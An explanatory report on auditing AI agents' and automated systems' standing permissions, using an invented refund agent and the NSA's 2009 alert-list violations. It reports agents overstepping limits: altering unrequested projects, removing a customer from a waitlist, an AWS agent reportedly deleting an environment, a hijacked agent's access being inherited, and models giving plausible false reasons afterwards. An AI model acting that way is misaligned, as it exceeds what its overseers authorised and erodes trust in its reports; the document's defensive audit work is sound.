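# Auditing the Use of Broad Standing Permissions by Automated Systems

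## What standing permissions are and how they are overused

A standing permission authorises many future actions in advance, until it expires or somebody withdraws it. For example, a backup script has standing permission to read a company's files every night, and a payroll program has standing permission to pay the staff every month. Both are automated systems, meaning software that acts without a person deciding each action. AI agents are also automated systems, in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, a database or a command line.

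Standing permissions differ from prior approval, in which a person or a separate check decides on a particular action before it happens. Some arrangements fall between the two. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes coding agents that request approval for every command, others that take a single grant for a whole session, and a fully automatic mode that skips approvals. Security teams also use just-in-time access, which Badman and Kosinski (2026), in *What is just-in-time access?*, define as permission to use specific resources only when needed, with automatic withdrawal once the task is done. This shortens the time a permission lasts but does not require anyone to look at the individual actions, so a grant that lasts an hour and covers many actions is still a standing permission for that hour.

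The intended limits of a standing permission are the actions, resources, purposes, amounts and period that the person who gave it meant to allow. Use outside those limits is overuse, even if the software allows it.

This report uses an invented example of an online shop whose AI agent handles refunds. The agent may refund up to $100 per order without approval, and only for undelivered or defective goods. It holds 60 permissions in the shop's systems and used 9 of them in the last 90 days. It made 40,000 refunds over the quarter. A payment system can enforce the $100 limit by comparing two numbers, but that comparison can't establish whether a kettle was defective. Much of the difficulty of auditing comes from limits like the one on defective goods.

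### Why organisations grant them, and what they give up

The most obvious reason is volume. Spending one minute checking each of the shop's 40,000 refunds would take a clerk about 667 hours, more than the roughly 520 hours a full-time employee works in a quarter. Customers would also have to wait for their money.

People who approve requests all day also get tired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents, then ran a wider survey of 115. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". Among survey respondents who answered the questions on permissions, about a fifth said they approve requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports from a sample recruited through contacts and online forums, and people probably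 understate their own carelessness. The paper also cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts among users of the coding agent Claude Code. A tired approver who accepts requests at that rate has come close to giving a standing permission without deciding to.

Prior approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, which some users accept because the alternative is hundreds of prompts per session. But in 31 reports, some of them among those 80, prompts gave the user too little information, for instance by showing a command but not its effect on the files. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they cannot show whether automatic approval is riskier than approval of each action. In an experiment by Yan, summarised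 by Salerno and colleagues, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or automated review, yet in most cases of overreach a person had explicitly approved the action.

Broad permissions also have an older cause, which lies in how organizations manage staff access. Since the 1970s, security specialists have recommended least privilege, the principle that each user should hold only the access that the task at hand requires. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), enterprises settled for permissions by job role because nobody could reset a person's access for every task. The paper argues that this constraint does not apply to AI agents, because an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the necessary permissions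 when the task is assigned.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends default standing permissions for routine tasks with low stakes and easily reversible effects. For high-stakes tasks, it recommends access that lasts only as long as the immediate task, with human approval where appropriate. This distinction is sensible, but someone who judges the stakes action by action will underestimate what a permission allows in total. For the refund agent, a single $100 refund is low-stakes, but a permission that covers 40,000 of them could release as much as $4 million in a quarter, and recovering money from customers is slow.

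An organisation that grants a standing permission gives up the chance to review each action before it takes effect. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system with permission to run arbitrary code on a machine. Because a person no longer reviews each action, the system can run code without its user's knowledge. The paper recommends weighing this loss of oversight separately for each permission.

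A broad permission is also valuable to an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. To reduce friction, its owner gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The log entries look legitimate because they all carry the trusted agent's identity.

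In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) propose that software decide whether to authorise each tool call when it occurs, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the session. They also want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, to stay within what that person delegated, and to remain open to challenge afterwards. Based on their reading of 89 sources, few documented deployments do all three reliably. A check at each call would help. It would stop a $140 refund, but without evidence about the product it would still allow a $40 refund for a working kettle that was reported as defective.

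### Three faults that need different tests

A standing permission can go wrong in three ways, and a test for one will often miss the others.

An excess permission is one that a system holds but does not need for its assigned work, whether or not the system has used it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings but needs only those of the person making the request. If the bot is still in daily use and has only ever opened the right calendars, the only fault is that its access is too broad. An auditor finds this fault by comparing the bot's permissions with what its job requires.

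Broad standing permissions tend to pile up. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read role because it is quick to set up. When the agent's job grows to include repairs, it also needs to write data, so the team grants broader access than it intended and moves on.

Overuse is a fault in how an agent uses a permission, so it can occur even when the permission fits the job exactly. Suppose the refund agent pays $40 to a customer who only changed her mind about a lamp. The agent needs the power to make refunds, the shop still wants it to make them, and $40 is well under the cap. But the payment is outside the limits because the lamp arrived and works. Inspecting the agent's access would not reveal this, so somebody has to check the refund and the reason for it.

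Practitioners report much the same thing. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and rewrote a project's introductory document. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* describes a stranger case, in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. This achieved what its user had asked for, but the user had not explicitly approved the removal and the agent could not reverse it.

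Finally, a system may keep a permission after the work has ended. Suppose a company gives a script exactly the access it needs to copy customer records from one database to another. The script does nothing improper and finishes in March, but its credential still works in June, though nothing has used it since March.

One could object that the permission has now become an excess permission, since no work needs it. That is true, but the evidence is different. To find excess, the auditor compares access with a current assignment; here the auditor must find out whether there is still an assignment at all, and that information usually sits with a project manager and not in a log. Measures of unused permissions can even point the wrong way. If a nightly job carries on after its project has closed, it may exercise every permission it holds, and a usage report will find nothing idle. (Each of those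 runs is also overuse, because the period is one of the intended limits.)

Designers of AI agents have neglected this last fault in particular. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that retain memory and other state over time, found that only 72 of 435 works dealt with authority. The works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost none to withdraw them dynamically, let them expire, or audit whether the permission behind an action was current when the agent acted. Commercial products do better. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems and five commercial agents, and found that most of the commercial agents let users keep control over permissions they have already granted, while few of the research systems do. But users still have to remember to use that control. According to Microsoft, temporary access without an expiry mechanism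 "becomes permanent access in practice".

Real incidents often involve several faults at once, and people then argue about which one to blame. In December 2025, an outage hit a cost-tracking service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to TechTarget, an anonymous source told the Financial Times that Kiro, an AWS coding agent, had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon disputed parts of the newspaper's account and blamed a misconfigured role. In The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, a spokesperson says an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected" and calls this an access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue.

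The two accounts are compatible, since Amazon's describes an excess permission and the source's describes what the agent did with it. Correcting the role would remove the excess permission but leave open whether anyone had meant the agent to delete a working environment. AWS also made peer review mandatory for production access, which is a partial return to prior approval.

The same distinction limits what narrower grants can achieve. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* proposes working out permissions afresh for each task, which should reduce excess permissions and leave fewer in place when a task ends. As the paper points out, nobody can misuse a credential that the system never received. But the refund agent needs permission to make refunds whenever it handles a refund request, so the customer who changed her mind would still get her $40.

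### Audits, live monitoring and access reviews

In a retrospective audit, someone checks whether past actions stayed within the intended limits. Live monitoring and access reviews overlap with this, but neither can replace it.

Live monitoring runs while the system is working, so it can prevent harm that an audit would find too late. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's credentials as soon as a detector flags suspicious behaviour. But a monitor has to work quickly, and it often checks for unusual behaviour instead of forbidden behaviour. For example, the security catalogue of NIST, the American standards institute, has a control named "Account Monitoring for Atypical Usage". If the refund agent has paid change-of-mind refunds since its first day, those refunds are typical usage, and this kind of monitoring may not flag them.

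An access review checks who holds which permission. The NIST text in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* requires organisations to review users' privileges periodically, confirm that they are still needed, and reassign or remove them if necessary. Such a review is the natural way to find excess and forgotten permissions. But a reviewer can complete it without examining any actions, so the refund agent's permission to make refunds would pass every time.

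The three activities can share records. NIST's log review control, reproduced in *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, lists continuous monitoring and Inspector General audits as separate processes that both benefit from log review.

### The steps of an audit

A full audit of a standing permission covers all three faults. Its steps run in this order:

1. State the intended limits in writing: which actions, on which resources, for what purposes, up to what amounts and for how long. For the refund agent, these include the $100 cap and the two acceptable reasons.
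2. Choose the look-back window, which is the past period whose records the audit will examine, and gather the records of what the system did. The shop might take the last 90 days.
3. Compare the permissions that the system holds with those that its work needs, and confirm that the work is still going on. The refund agent's 51 idle permissions are candidates for removal, though some may serve a task that comes round once a year.
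4. Decide what counts as one use, known as the unit of review, and judge the uses against the limits, either all of them or a sample. The share within the limits is the compliance rate.
5. Search the whole log for suspect uses. A sample can easily miss a handful of bad refunds among 40,000.
6. Decide whether to renew, narrow or withdraw the permission. Here the organisation compares the results with its thresholds, the stated numbers that trigger a review, a return to prior approval, or withdrawal.

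Small choices in the early steps can change the result. For example, the shop caps refunds at $100 per order. If the auditor reviews each refund separately, two $80 refunds on the same order both pass, even though together they exceed the cap by $60.

The limits come first because an auditor who starts with the log will be tempted to treat whatever the system usually did as what the shop wanted. Past approvals are also a poor guide. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline, and that software should not treat it alone as evidence of what a user wants in future. The log may also lack information the auditor needs. Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within scope. If the shop's log holds only order numbers and amounts,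 the auditor will have to look for the reasons for the system's actions in delivery records and customers' messages.

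## Establishing what was allowed and what was done

"The agent may handle refunds" is hard to audit because almost any payment to a customer could count as handling a refund. The auditor has to break the permission into limits that a particular action either meets or breaks. Seven limits cover most permissions: the holder, the action, the resource, the purpose, the amount or rate, the period and the conditions.

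The table does this for the refund agent. The shop's manager had stated only the $100 cap and the two acceptable reasons, so the auditor would have to ask her to confirm the other entries.

| Limit | What the refund agent may do | Where to look | Can a log settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The refund agent acts, through its own account | Account and program behind each refund | Yes, if nobody else uses the account |
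| Action | Return money already paid; no vouchers or price changes | Type of transaction | Yes |
| Resource | Orders from the shop's own website | Order number, matched with the order database | Yes |
| Purpose | Compensate for undelivered or defective goods | Delivery records, customers' messages, photographs | Seldom; somebody has to judge the evidence |
| Amount or rate | At most $100 per order, adding all refunds together | Total refunded for each order number | Yes |
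| Period | 1 January to 31 December | Time of the refund | Yes |
| Conditions | The customer asked for a refund, and the money returns to the card that paid | Customer's request, card reference | Mostly |

Software could check most of these limits overnight for all 40,000 refunds, but even the simple limits require a few decisions first. If a customer paid in euros, the auditor has to know whether to convert the refund at the rate on the day of the order or the day of the refund, since it may come to $98 at one rate and $101 at the other.

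It is harder to establish whether a refund served its permitted purpose. A courier's scan is decent evidence that a parcel arrived, but a thief may have taken it from the doorstep afterwards. The only evidence that a kettle was defective may be the customer's word. The shop can reduce disagreement among reviewers by writing down what counts as enough evidence, such as a photograph of the fault or earlier complaints about the same batch. Reviewers will still differ on some refunds, and they need to be able to answer "can't tell" when the records are inconclusive.

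The manager also set no limit on the total the agent may pay out in a quarter. The auditor should report this as a gap in the permission. It would be wrong to invent a limit afterwards and count refunds above it as overuse.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

Many permissions begin with a short message asking for access and a reply granting it. To reconstruct the limits, the auditor can collect the original request, the contract with the payment company, the shop's refund policy and the agent's written instructions. The request shows what the agent's owner said the access was for, and the contract shows what an outside party will accept. The software's settings show only what the agent was able to do, which is weak evidence of what anyone wanted. The manager should correct and sign the auditor's draft of the limits before anyone looks at the results.

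The documents will sometimes conflict. Suppose the request sets a limit of $100 per order, the agent's instructions set a limit of $100 per refund, and the published policy lets customers return anything within 14 days for any reason. The policy may not really conflict with the other two, because it sets out what the shop owes its customers, and the shop can honour it by having clerks handle changes of mind. The request and the instructions do conflict. A document from the person with authority to grant the permission should prevail over one from the people who use it, and neither can override the law or a binding contract.

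If the conflict remains, the auditor should ask the manager and apply the narrower reading until she answers. The auditor should also report the affected refunds separately, because counting them as overuse would be harsh on staff who followed a plausible instruction, while counting them as compliant would let the users of a permission set their own limits. Something close to this happened at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers intelligence from communications.

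### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first authorised the NSA to collect telephone companies' call records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact, when, and for how long, but not what anyone said. Nearly all of them concerned people nobody was investigating, so the court attached strict conditions to their use. It renewed the permission repeatedly over the next three years.

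The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) describes the main condition. NSA staff could access the "archived data" only by starting from a known telephone number, and only when specific facts supported a reasonable suspicion that the number was associated with a terrorist group covered by the order. If an American used the number, the suspicion could not rest solely on activities the First Amendment protects, such as speech.

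The NSA already had an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared this list with the new call records. It looked mainly for contact between foreign numbers of interest and U.S. numbers, and alerted an analyst when it found a match. If the listed number had approval under the court's standard, the software then traced its contacts through the stored records. If not, the software stopped, and a supervisor could decide whether the number met the standard.

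On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935 had approval. The software was therefore checking the other 15,900 (89%) against the call records without the suspicion that the court required.

The NSA explained that its staff used "archived" to mean stored in the analysts' database, so they believed that the condition did not apply to records that were still arriving. An NSA lawyer approved procedures on this basis the day after the court's first order. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court wrote in its *Order* (2009) that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided when and where to store the records, so under this reading it could have made compliance optional.

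The NSA's position had some support, because the word was in the order and the software did not trace contacts until a number had approval. The NSA also reviewed the 275 intelligence reports it had issued from the call records and found none that traced contacts from an unapproved number. But in one case an alert on an unapproved number led a supervisor to approve it, and the resulting search produced a report to the FBI that named 11 new numbers. The comparison was therefore already a use of the records. The NSA also had a chance to settle the point with the court in April 2006, when its Inspector General's office suggested that the order spell out the alert process, but the staff responsible did not adopt the suggestion.

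The court could not correct the mistake because the NSA had described the list to it wrongly. In a report of August 2006, the agency told the court that a foreign number went on the list only if it met the standard. The lawyer who drafted the report had asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected the error, and every later report up to December 2008 contained similar wording.

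The reports also gave the wrong size for the list. The last one put it at 27,090 numbers in early November 2008, but that figure came from a separate table of approval decisions. About ten weeks later, the list itself had 17,835 numbers. Anyone who had counted the list and compared the two figures would have had good reason to ask what was on it.

The error came to light on 9 January 2009, when Department of Justice lawyers asked about the alert process during a briefing at the NSA. The answer did not match what the court had been told. The lawyers followed up by email that day, received confirmation on 14 January and notified the court on 15 January. The NSA then tried to repair the process, loaded the wrong list by mistake, and shut it down entirely on 24 January. Department staff had attended at least eight earlier oversight sessions, and the NSA found no sign that anyone had raised the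 unapproved numbers at any of them.

The filings indicate that earlier audits had not covered these automated queries. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009), audits before 15 January 2009 were either spot checks of analysts' queries or limited to a single day's queries. The NSA director's answers to the court, attached to the earlier memorandum, similarly describe oversight offices examining how staff approved numbers, what data came in, and how people searched the stored records. The Inspector General's office took an interest in the alert list in 2006, but staff told it that the numbers on the list had approval, so it concentrated on searches of the stored data. None of these accounts describes an audit of the daily comparison itself.

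The NSA's director ordered a review of the whole system, which soon found a second automated tool with the same fault. From May 2006 to February 2009, this tool had searched the call records without requiring approval for the numbers it used. It showed analysts how many calls a number had made or received, how many other numbers it had been in contact with, and the dates of the first and last calls, but not the other numbers themselves. A full audit of analysts' queries since November 2008 also found three people who had searched on 14 unapproved numbers. A spot check had already caught two others, who had made 280 improper queries.

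In its report on the review that June, the NSA (2009) described how the reviewers extracted 93 requirements from the court's order and the government's application and supporting declaration, mapped how the parts of the system fitted together, and checked each part against the requirements. They found nine new areas of concern. One was that about 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center had been able to open search results in a shared database, although the court's rules restricted what could leave the NSA. In summer 2008 the NSA had disabled the button that led to the database, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in.

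On 2 March 2009, before the review had ended, the court let the collection continue but went back to requiring its prior approval in each case before the NSA could search the records for intelligence, except to meet an imminent threat to life. It judged that a critical part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The NSA had admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system, so nobody could have said with confidence whether it complied.

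### What the record must contain

The court had required a log. According to an Inspector General's report attached to the Department of Justice memorandum, the log had to record the user's login, the computer's network address, the date and time, and the search request for each search of the stored records. One database showed that this list was incomplete.

Analysts used this database to check the details of individual calls. They were allowed to enter a number one or two contacts away from an approved one, and the log recorded the number they entered. The NSA found that the log did not always show the approved number from which the search had started. The log had every field the order required, but an auditor could not tell from it whether a search was allowed. In January 2009 the NSA added a field for the approved number.

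It is safer to design a log by going through the table of limits and asking which field would test each one. For the refund agent, the record needs:

- **The permission and its changes.** The auditor needs the text, who granted it, and the dates on which each version applied. If the manager raised the cap from $50 to $100 on 1 March, a $90 refund was overuse in February and acceptable in April.
- **Each action.** This means the order number, the amount, the card, the exact time and the result. Refused attempts belong here too, since they show what the agent tried to do.
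- **The identity that acted.** The log should name the account and the program, along with the program's version.
- **The person or task behind the action.** For most refunds this will be the number of a customer's request. For others it may be the employee who started the agent's session.
- **The reason at the time.** The agent should record why it made the refund and point to the evidence it used, such as a particular message or delivery record.

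The last item, the reason, should be recorded before the payment. Someone who writes it after an auditor has asked can make it fit the rule, and a language model can produce a convincing explanation for a refund that it made on other grounds. Recording the reason first removes the first problem and reduces the second. Even a label written promptly can be wrong, as it was for some of the FBI's mislabelled queries, so the entry should include something the auditor can check, such as "Defective: customer's message of 4 May says the kettle does not heat" instead of only "Defective".

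An auditor also needs to check that recorded approvals were properly given. The NSA kept a table of every phone number considered for approval, with the decision. By February 2009, staff had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved although no lawyer had done the review that the court required. A program that consulted the table would have found nothing wrong with them. An auditor would have needed a link from each entry to the lawyer's decision to discover that the reviews were missing.

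### Working out who acted

Suppose the refund agent, a nightly script and two clerks all use one account called "refunds". The log then records that the account made a payment, but not which of the four was responsible. The auditor may be able to attribute some payments by the computer they came from or the time of day. For example, a clerk probably didn't make three hundred refunds in a minute. But a single refund at eleven in the morning could be anyone's, and guessing would make the agent's compliance rate meaningless. The auditor should leave such refunds unattributed and report the shared account as a fault, because nobody can test the holder limit while the account is shared. The lasting fix is to give each system and each person a separate account.

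An AI agent may work through an employee's own login. If a clerk named Maria connects an agent to her account to clear her backlog, the payment system will attribute everything it does to her, even if she was away at the time. The system will also apply Maria's refund limit of $500, even if the agent was meant to stop at $100. The record has to show that the agent acted and that it did so for Maria. If the agent passes part of the job to another program, it also has to pass on the task number, or auditors won't be able to trace the work past the handover.

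The NSA's second tool shows what can happen when software acts for people with different rights. It used the system's certificate to access the call records, then combined the results with those from other databases. Analysts who were not authorised to see the call records received answers drawn partly from them and could not tell where the answers came from. Checking the certificate would not have revealed the problem, because it was valid. The useful check would have been whether the analyst who made the request was authorised to see the call records.

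Correct attribution doesn't establish intent, either. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court described 31 analysts who searched the call records over five days in April 2008 "without being aware they were doing so". They used 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA then changed the software so that analysts had to deliberately switch on access to these records. One analyst failed to install the new version and searched on five more unapproved numbers, and the two analysts responsible for the 280 improper queries appear to have made them after the change was fully in place. A log with all of these people correctly identified would have established the overuse, but explaining it would have required interviews or a look at what else they were doing at the time.

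### Testing whether the log is complete

If the refund agent's log leaves out some refunds, it may show 100% compliance only because the refunds that broke the rules are missing. The auditor should therefore test whether the log is complete before relying on it.

It makes sense to start by listing every account, program and database that can reach the resource and checking that each one leaves a record. The NSA's compliance office had never audited the database where the agency later added the missing field, because it did not know the database existed until January 2009. Although the database had crashed in September 2008, the NSA recovered enough data to audit samples of searches going back to 2006. It found no improper searches in those samples, but nobody could have known that before the audit.

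Next, the auditor can compare the log with the records of the system that received the actions. The shop's log might show 40,000 refunds in the quarter while the payment company's statement shows 40,212. Some of the difference may be harmless, such as refunds made just before midnight on the last day. The remaining refunds were made by a route the log does not cover. Matching individual payment references is better than comparing totals, because 30 missing refunds and 30 duplicate entries would leave the totals equal. The payment company's statement is especially useful because neither the agent nor the shop's staff can edit it.

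The NSA's Inspector General had recommended a comparison of this kind in September 2006, in which staff would regularly check the list of approved numbers against the log of numbers searched. Managers agreed, but said the logs were hard to use and the work depended on borrowing two programmers. The check would have been valuable for analysts' searches, but it might still have missed the alert list. A comparison can only find what appears in at least one of the two records, and these logs covered searches of stored records, while the alert software worked on records as they arrived.

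Test refunds help with this. The auditor sets up a few test orders, has the agent refund them, notes the times, and then looks for the refunds in the log. One refund should be above $100, to show whether the system refuses it and records the refusal. The auditor should repeat the test for each route on the list, and at a busy hour, since some systems lose entries only under heavy load.

The court's March 2009 order contains a good argument for such tests. In a separate matter, the NSA had told the court about filters meant to prevent it from collecting too much. In January 2009 the agency discovered that one filter had not worked since its site opened on 30 July 2008. A single test record on the opening day might have revealed this almost six months earlier. The court concluded that it could not consider a problem solved just because a technical remedy had been introduced, and it required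 a sworn statement that any such remedy had passed testing.

Finally, the auditor should look for gaps in the log. If entries are numbered, missing numbers are easy to find. If they are not, the auditor can look for unusual drops in activity, such as a Tuesday with no refunds in a shop that averages more than 400 a day. The auditor should also check who can delete entries. When part of a log fails these tests, the auditor should list the dates and routes it leaves uncovered, and should not assume that the missing actions resembled the recorded ones.

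### Legal duties to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Under Articles 19 and 26, the companies that supply the systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

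These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

The refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the shop could not rely on the Act to make its supplier provide logs. Even where the Act applies, its general logging rule does not require logs to record the permission, its limits or the person behind each action. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and which people verified the result.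 These records are closer to what an auditor needs, but they don't have to include the reason for the search.

Six months is also short for an audit. If the shop renews a permission once a year, it needs to keep records for at least a year plus the time the review takes, and organisations sometimes discover an AI agent's actions only after a delay. However, data protection law limits how long the shop may keep personal information. The shop could keep order numbers and amounts for longer than customers' messages. But the messages are often the only evidence that a kettle was defective, so somebody would have to check the reasons for refunds before deleting the messages.

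## Measuring permissions that are held but not needed

The log of what the refund agent did also reveals which of its permissions it never used. An auditor can turn this into an unused share in four steps:

1. List the grants. These include the roles and access keys attached to the agent's account, its group memberships, and anything it inherits from a folder or department above it.
2. Expand each role into single permissions and remove duplicates. If an "order manager" role contains 34 permissions, a "customer support" role contains 31, and 5 appear in both, the agent holds 60.
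3. Go through the log for the look-back window and mark every permission that at least one successful action used.
4. Divide the unmarked permissions by the total. The refund agent used 9 of its 60, so its unused share is (60 − 9) / 60 = 85%.

Matching log entries to permissions takes some care because one action can use several permissions. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* gives the example of someone who edits a virtual machine through a web page. The page also displays the machine's settings, so the edit uses the permission to view them. An auditor who marked only the editing permission as used would report the viewing permission as unused, and removing it would break the page.

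The result also depends on what counts as one permission. Oso, which sells software for managing permissions, counts each combination of an action and a type of resource as one permission. Under this definition, from Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), someone who can read 1,000 documents and opens one has used 100% of that permission. Oso therefore separately measures how many of the available records people open. Auditors of the refund agent need this second figure too, because the agent's permission to read orders counts as used even if it can read every order since the shop opened and needs only those with a refund request.

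An agent may still need a permission it has not used. It may also use permissions it doesn't need. The calendar bot that could read everybody's meetings, for example, might open them all daily when its job doesn't require it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites evidence that AI agents often choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. The auditor therefore still has to ask the agent's owner whether each of the 51 unused permissions (85%) is needed.

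### Weighting permissions by possible harm

Suppose a shop's agent holds 60 permissions and uses 9 of them. One of the 51 idle permissions lets the agent change the bank account that receives the shop's income. The shop removes the other 50 and overlooks this one. The agent now uses 9 of its 10 permissions, so its unused share has fallen from 85% to 10%, but anyone who takes control of it can still divert the shop's income.

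Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) describes two broad permissions in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. "View All Data" lets its holder read every record regardless of the usual sharing rules, and "Modify All Data" also lets the holder change and delete them. A simple count of permissions gives each the same weight as permission to view one kind of report.

An auditor can instead weight each permission by the harm it could do. Parkinson and colleagues suggest 1 point for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which covers changing settings and deciding who may do what. The table applies these weights to the refund agent and to an invented script that reports the shop's stock levels.

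| | Refund agent | Stock script |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions held | 60 | 60 |
| Used in 90 days | 9 | 2 |
| Unused | 51 (85%) | 58 (97%) |
| Unused, by type | 45 read, 5 write, 1 administer | 58 read |
| Weighted total of unused permissions | 45 + 15 + 9 = 69 | 58 |

The stock script holds more unneeded permissions, but the refund agent looks worse when those permissions are weighted, so the shop should deal with the refund agent first.

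These weights are still too mild for an audit. They score control of the bank account the same as reading nine kinds of record, which is far too low if the nine are product lists. Parkinson and colleagues designed the weights to set the price an agent pays for extra access, not to estimate loss. They also handle confidentiality separately, so reading customers' home addresses scores one point, the same as reading delivery prices.

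The shop could choose steeper weights, but any total can hide a dangerous permission among harmless ones. It is safer to list by name every idle permission that can move money, destroy records or grant access to others, and to use the score only to rank the rest. The auditor should fix the weights before seeing the results, or the owner of a badly ranked system will argue for different ones.

### What the cloud providers' tools measure

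Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer tools that compare permissions with use, and all three now work with a window of 90 days.

Amazon's IAM (identity and access management) Access Analyzer reports unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. The default lookback window is 90 days, as AWS showed when it introduced the feature, and customers can set it from 1 to 365 days. Amazon's Security Hub runs the same analysis against the company's activity log, with a fixed 90-day window.

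InfoQ (2023) reported that the feature, at launch, could detect unused individual actions for about 200 services. For other services, it could show only whether anyone had used the service at all. If an agent reads one file from such a service, the feature will not flag the agent's unused permission to delete files there.

Google's IAM recommender also analyses 90 days of use, and administrators can set how many days of data it needs before it makes a recommendation, as Google Cloud's *Configure role recommendation generation* explains. The recommender uses a machine-learning model to identify permissions that the holder has not used recently but will probably need, and it does not propose removing them. This may preserve a permission needed for a yearly job, but it may also preserve one that nobody needs. The auditor should ask to see which permissions the recommender kept because of the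 model's predictions, since they have not been used recently either.

Microsoft has withdrawn its specialised tool, Entra Permissions Management. Dadzie (2025), in *11 days remaining*, told customers that support would end on 1 November 2025 and they should move to another product. Microsoft kept some of the tool's analysis in Defender for Cloud, a broader security product that compares assigned permissions with their use across Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds.

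In December 2025, Microsoft announced that Defender for Cloud would identify inactive accounts by checking whether they had used their assigned roles in the past 90 days, instead of whether they had signed in during the past 45. The new test is better because an account can sign in every day without using its administrator role. But the change may make a company's count of inactive accounts rise or fall even if its permissions stay the same.

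### Yearly and emergency work

Suppose the refund agent prepares a tax summary on one day each January, using two permissions it needs for nothing else. A 90-day window placed at random has about a one in four chance of including that day. If the shop always audits at the end of June, the window will never include that day, and every audit will list both permissions as idle.

A 365-day window solves this, but Amazon's tool evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole window. It would produce no finding about a broad role granted ten months ago, even if the agent had never used it. It makes sense to run both analyses, the long one for old permissions and the short one for newer ones. The long one also needs a year of logs.

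A permission needed only in emergencies may go unused throughout any practical window. For example, the refund agent may hold a permission to cancel all pending refunds if the shop comes under a fraud attack, and years could pass without such an attack. For a permission like this, the auditor should ask the owner to name the emergency and show that the permission works, preferably in a drill, which also leaves an entry in the log.

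AWS's guidance for AI agents, *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, recommends combining automated analysis with human review for this reason. Software can scan every agent's role daily, but it can't detect that the business needs an idle permission for upcoming work. In the shop's case, the owner might say that the two tax permissions and the emergency one are needed. That would leave 48 of the 60 permissions, or 80%, for which nobody can name a use.

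A short window can also make an unneeded permission look necessary. If the agent misreads a request in May and exports the whole customer list, the export permission counts as used in a June audit. In the unused share, a permission used once by mistake counts the same as one used for 40,000 refunds. The auditor should look at how often the agent used each permission and ask about those with only one or two uses.

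### Counting exposure step by step

The unused share treats a permission as justified for the whole window if the agent used it once. But an agent may need a permission for ten seconds and hold it for a month. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a measure that takes this into account, called capability-step exposure. At each step of a task, the auditor counts the permissions that the agent could use but does not need at that step, then adds up the counts:

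CSE = |A₁ − P₁| + |A₂ − P₂| + … + |Aₙ − Pₙ|

Here A₁ is the set of permissions available to the agent at step 1, P₁ is the set it needs at that step, and the bars give the number of permissions in A₁ that are not in P₁.

In the example task, an agent reads a file, changes a configuration and sends a message. Each of these three steps needs one permission. The table shows how many unneeded permissions the agent can use at each step under three ways of granting them.

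| Way of granting | Read | Configure | Send | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at the start, kept to the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent uses all three permissions in every case, so the unused share is always 0% and would not distinguish a total of 6 from a total of 0.

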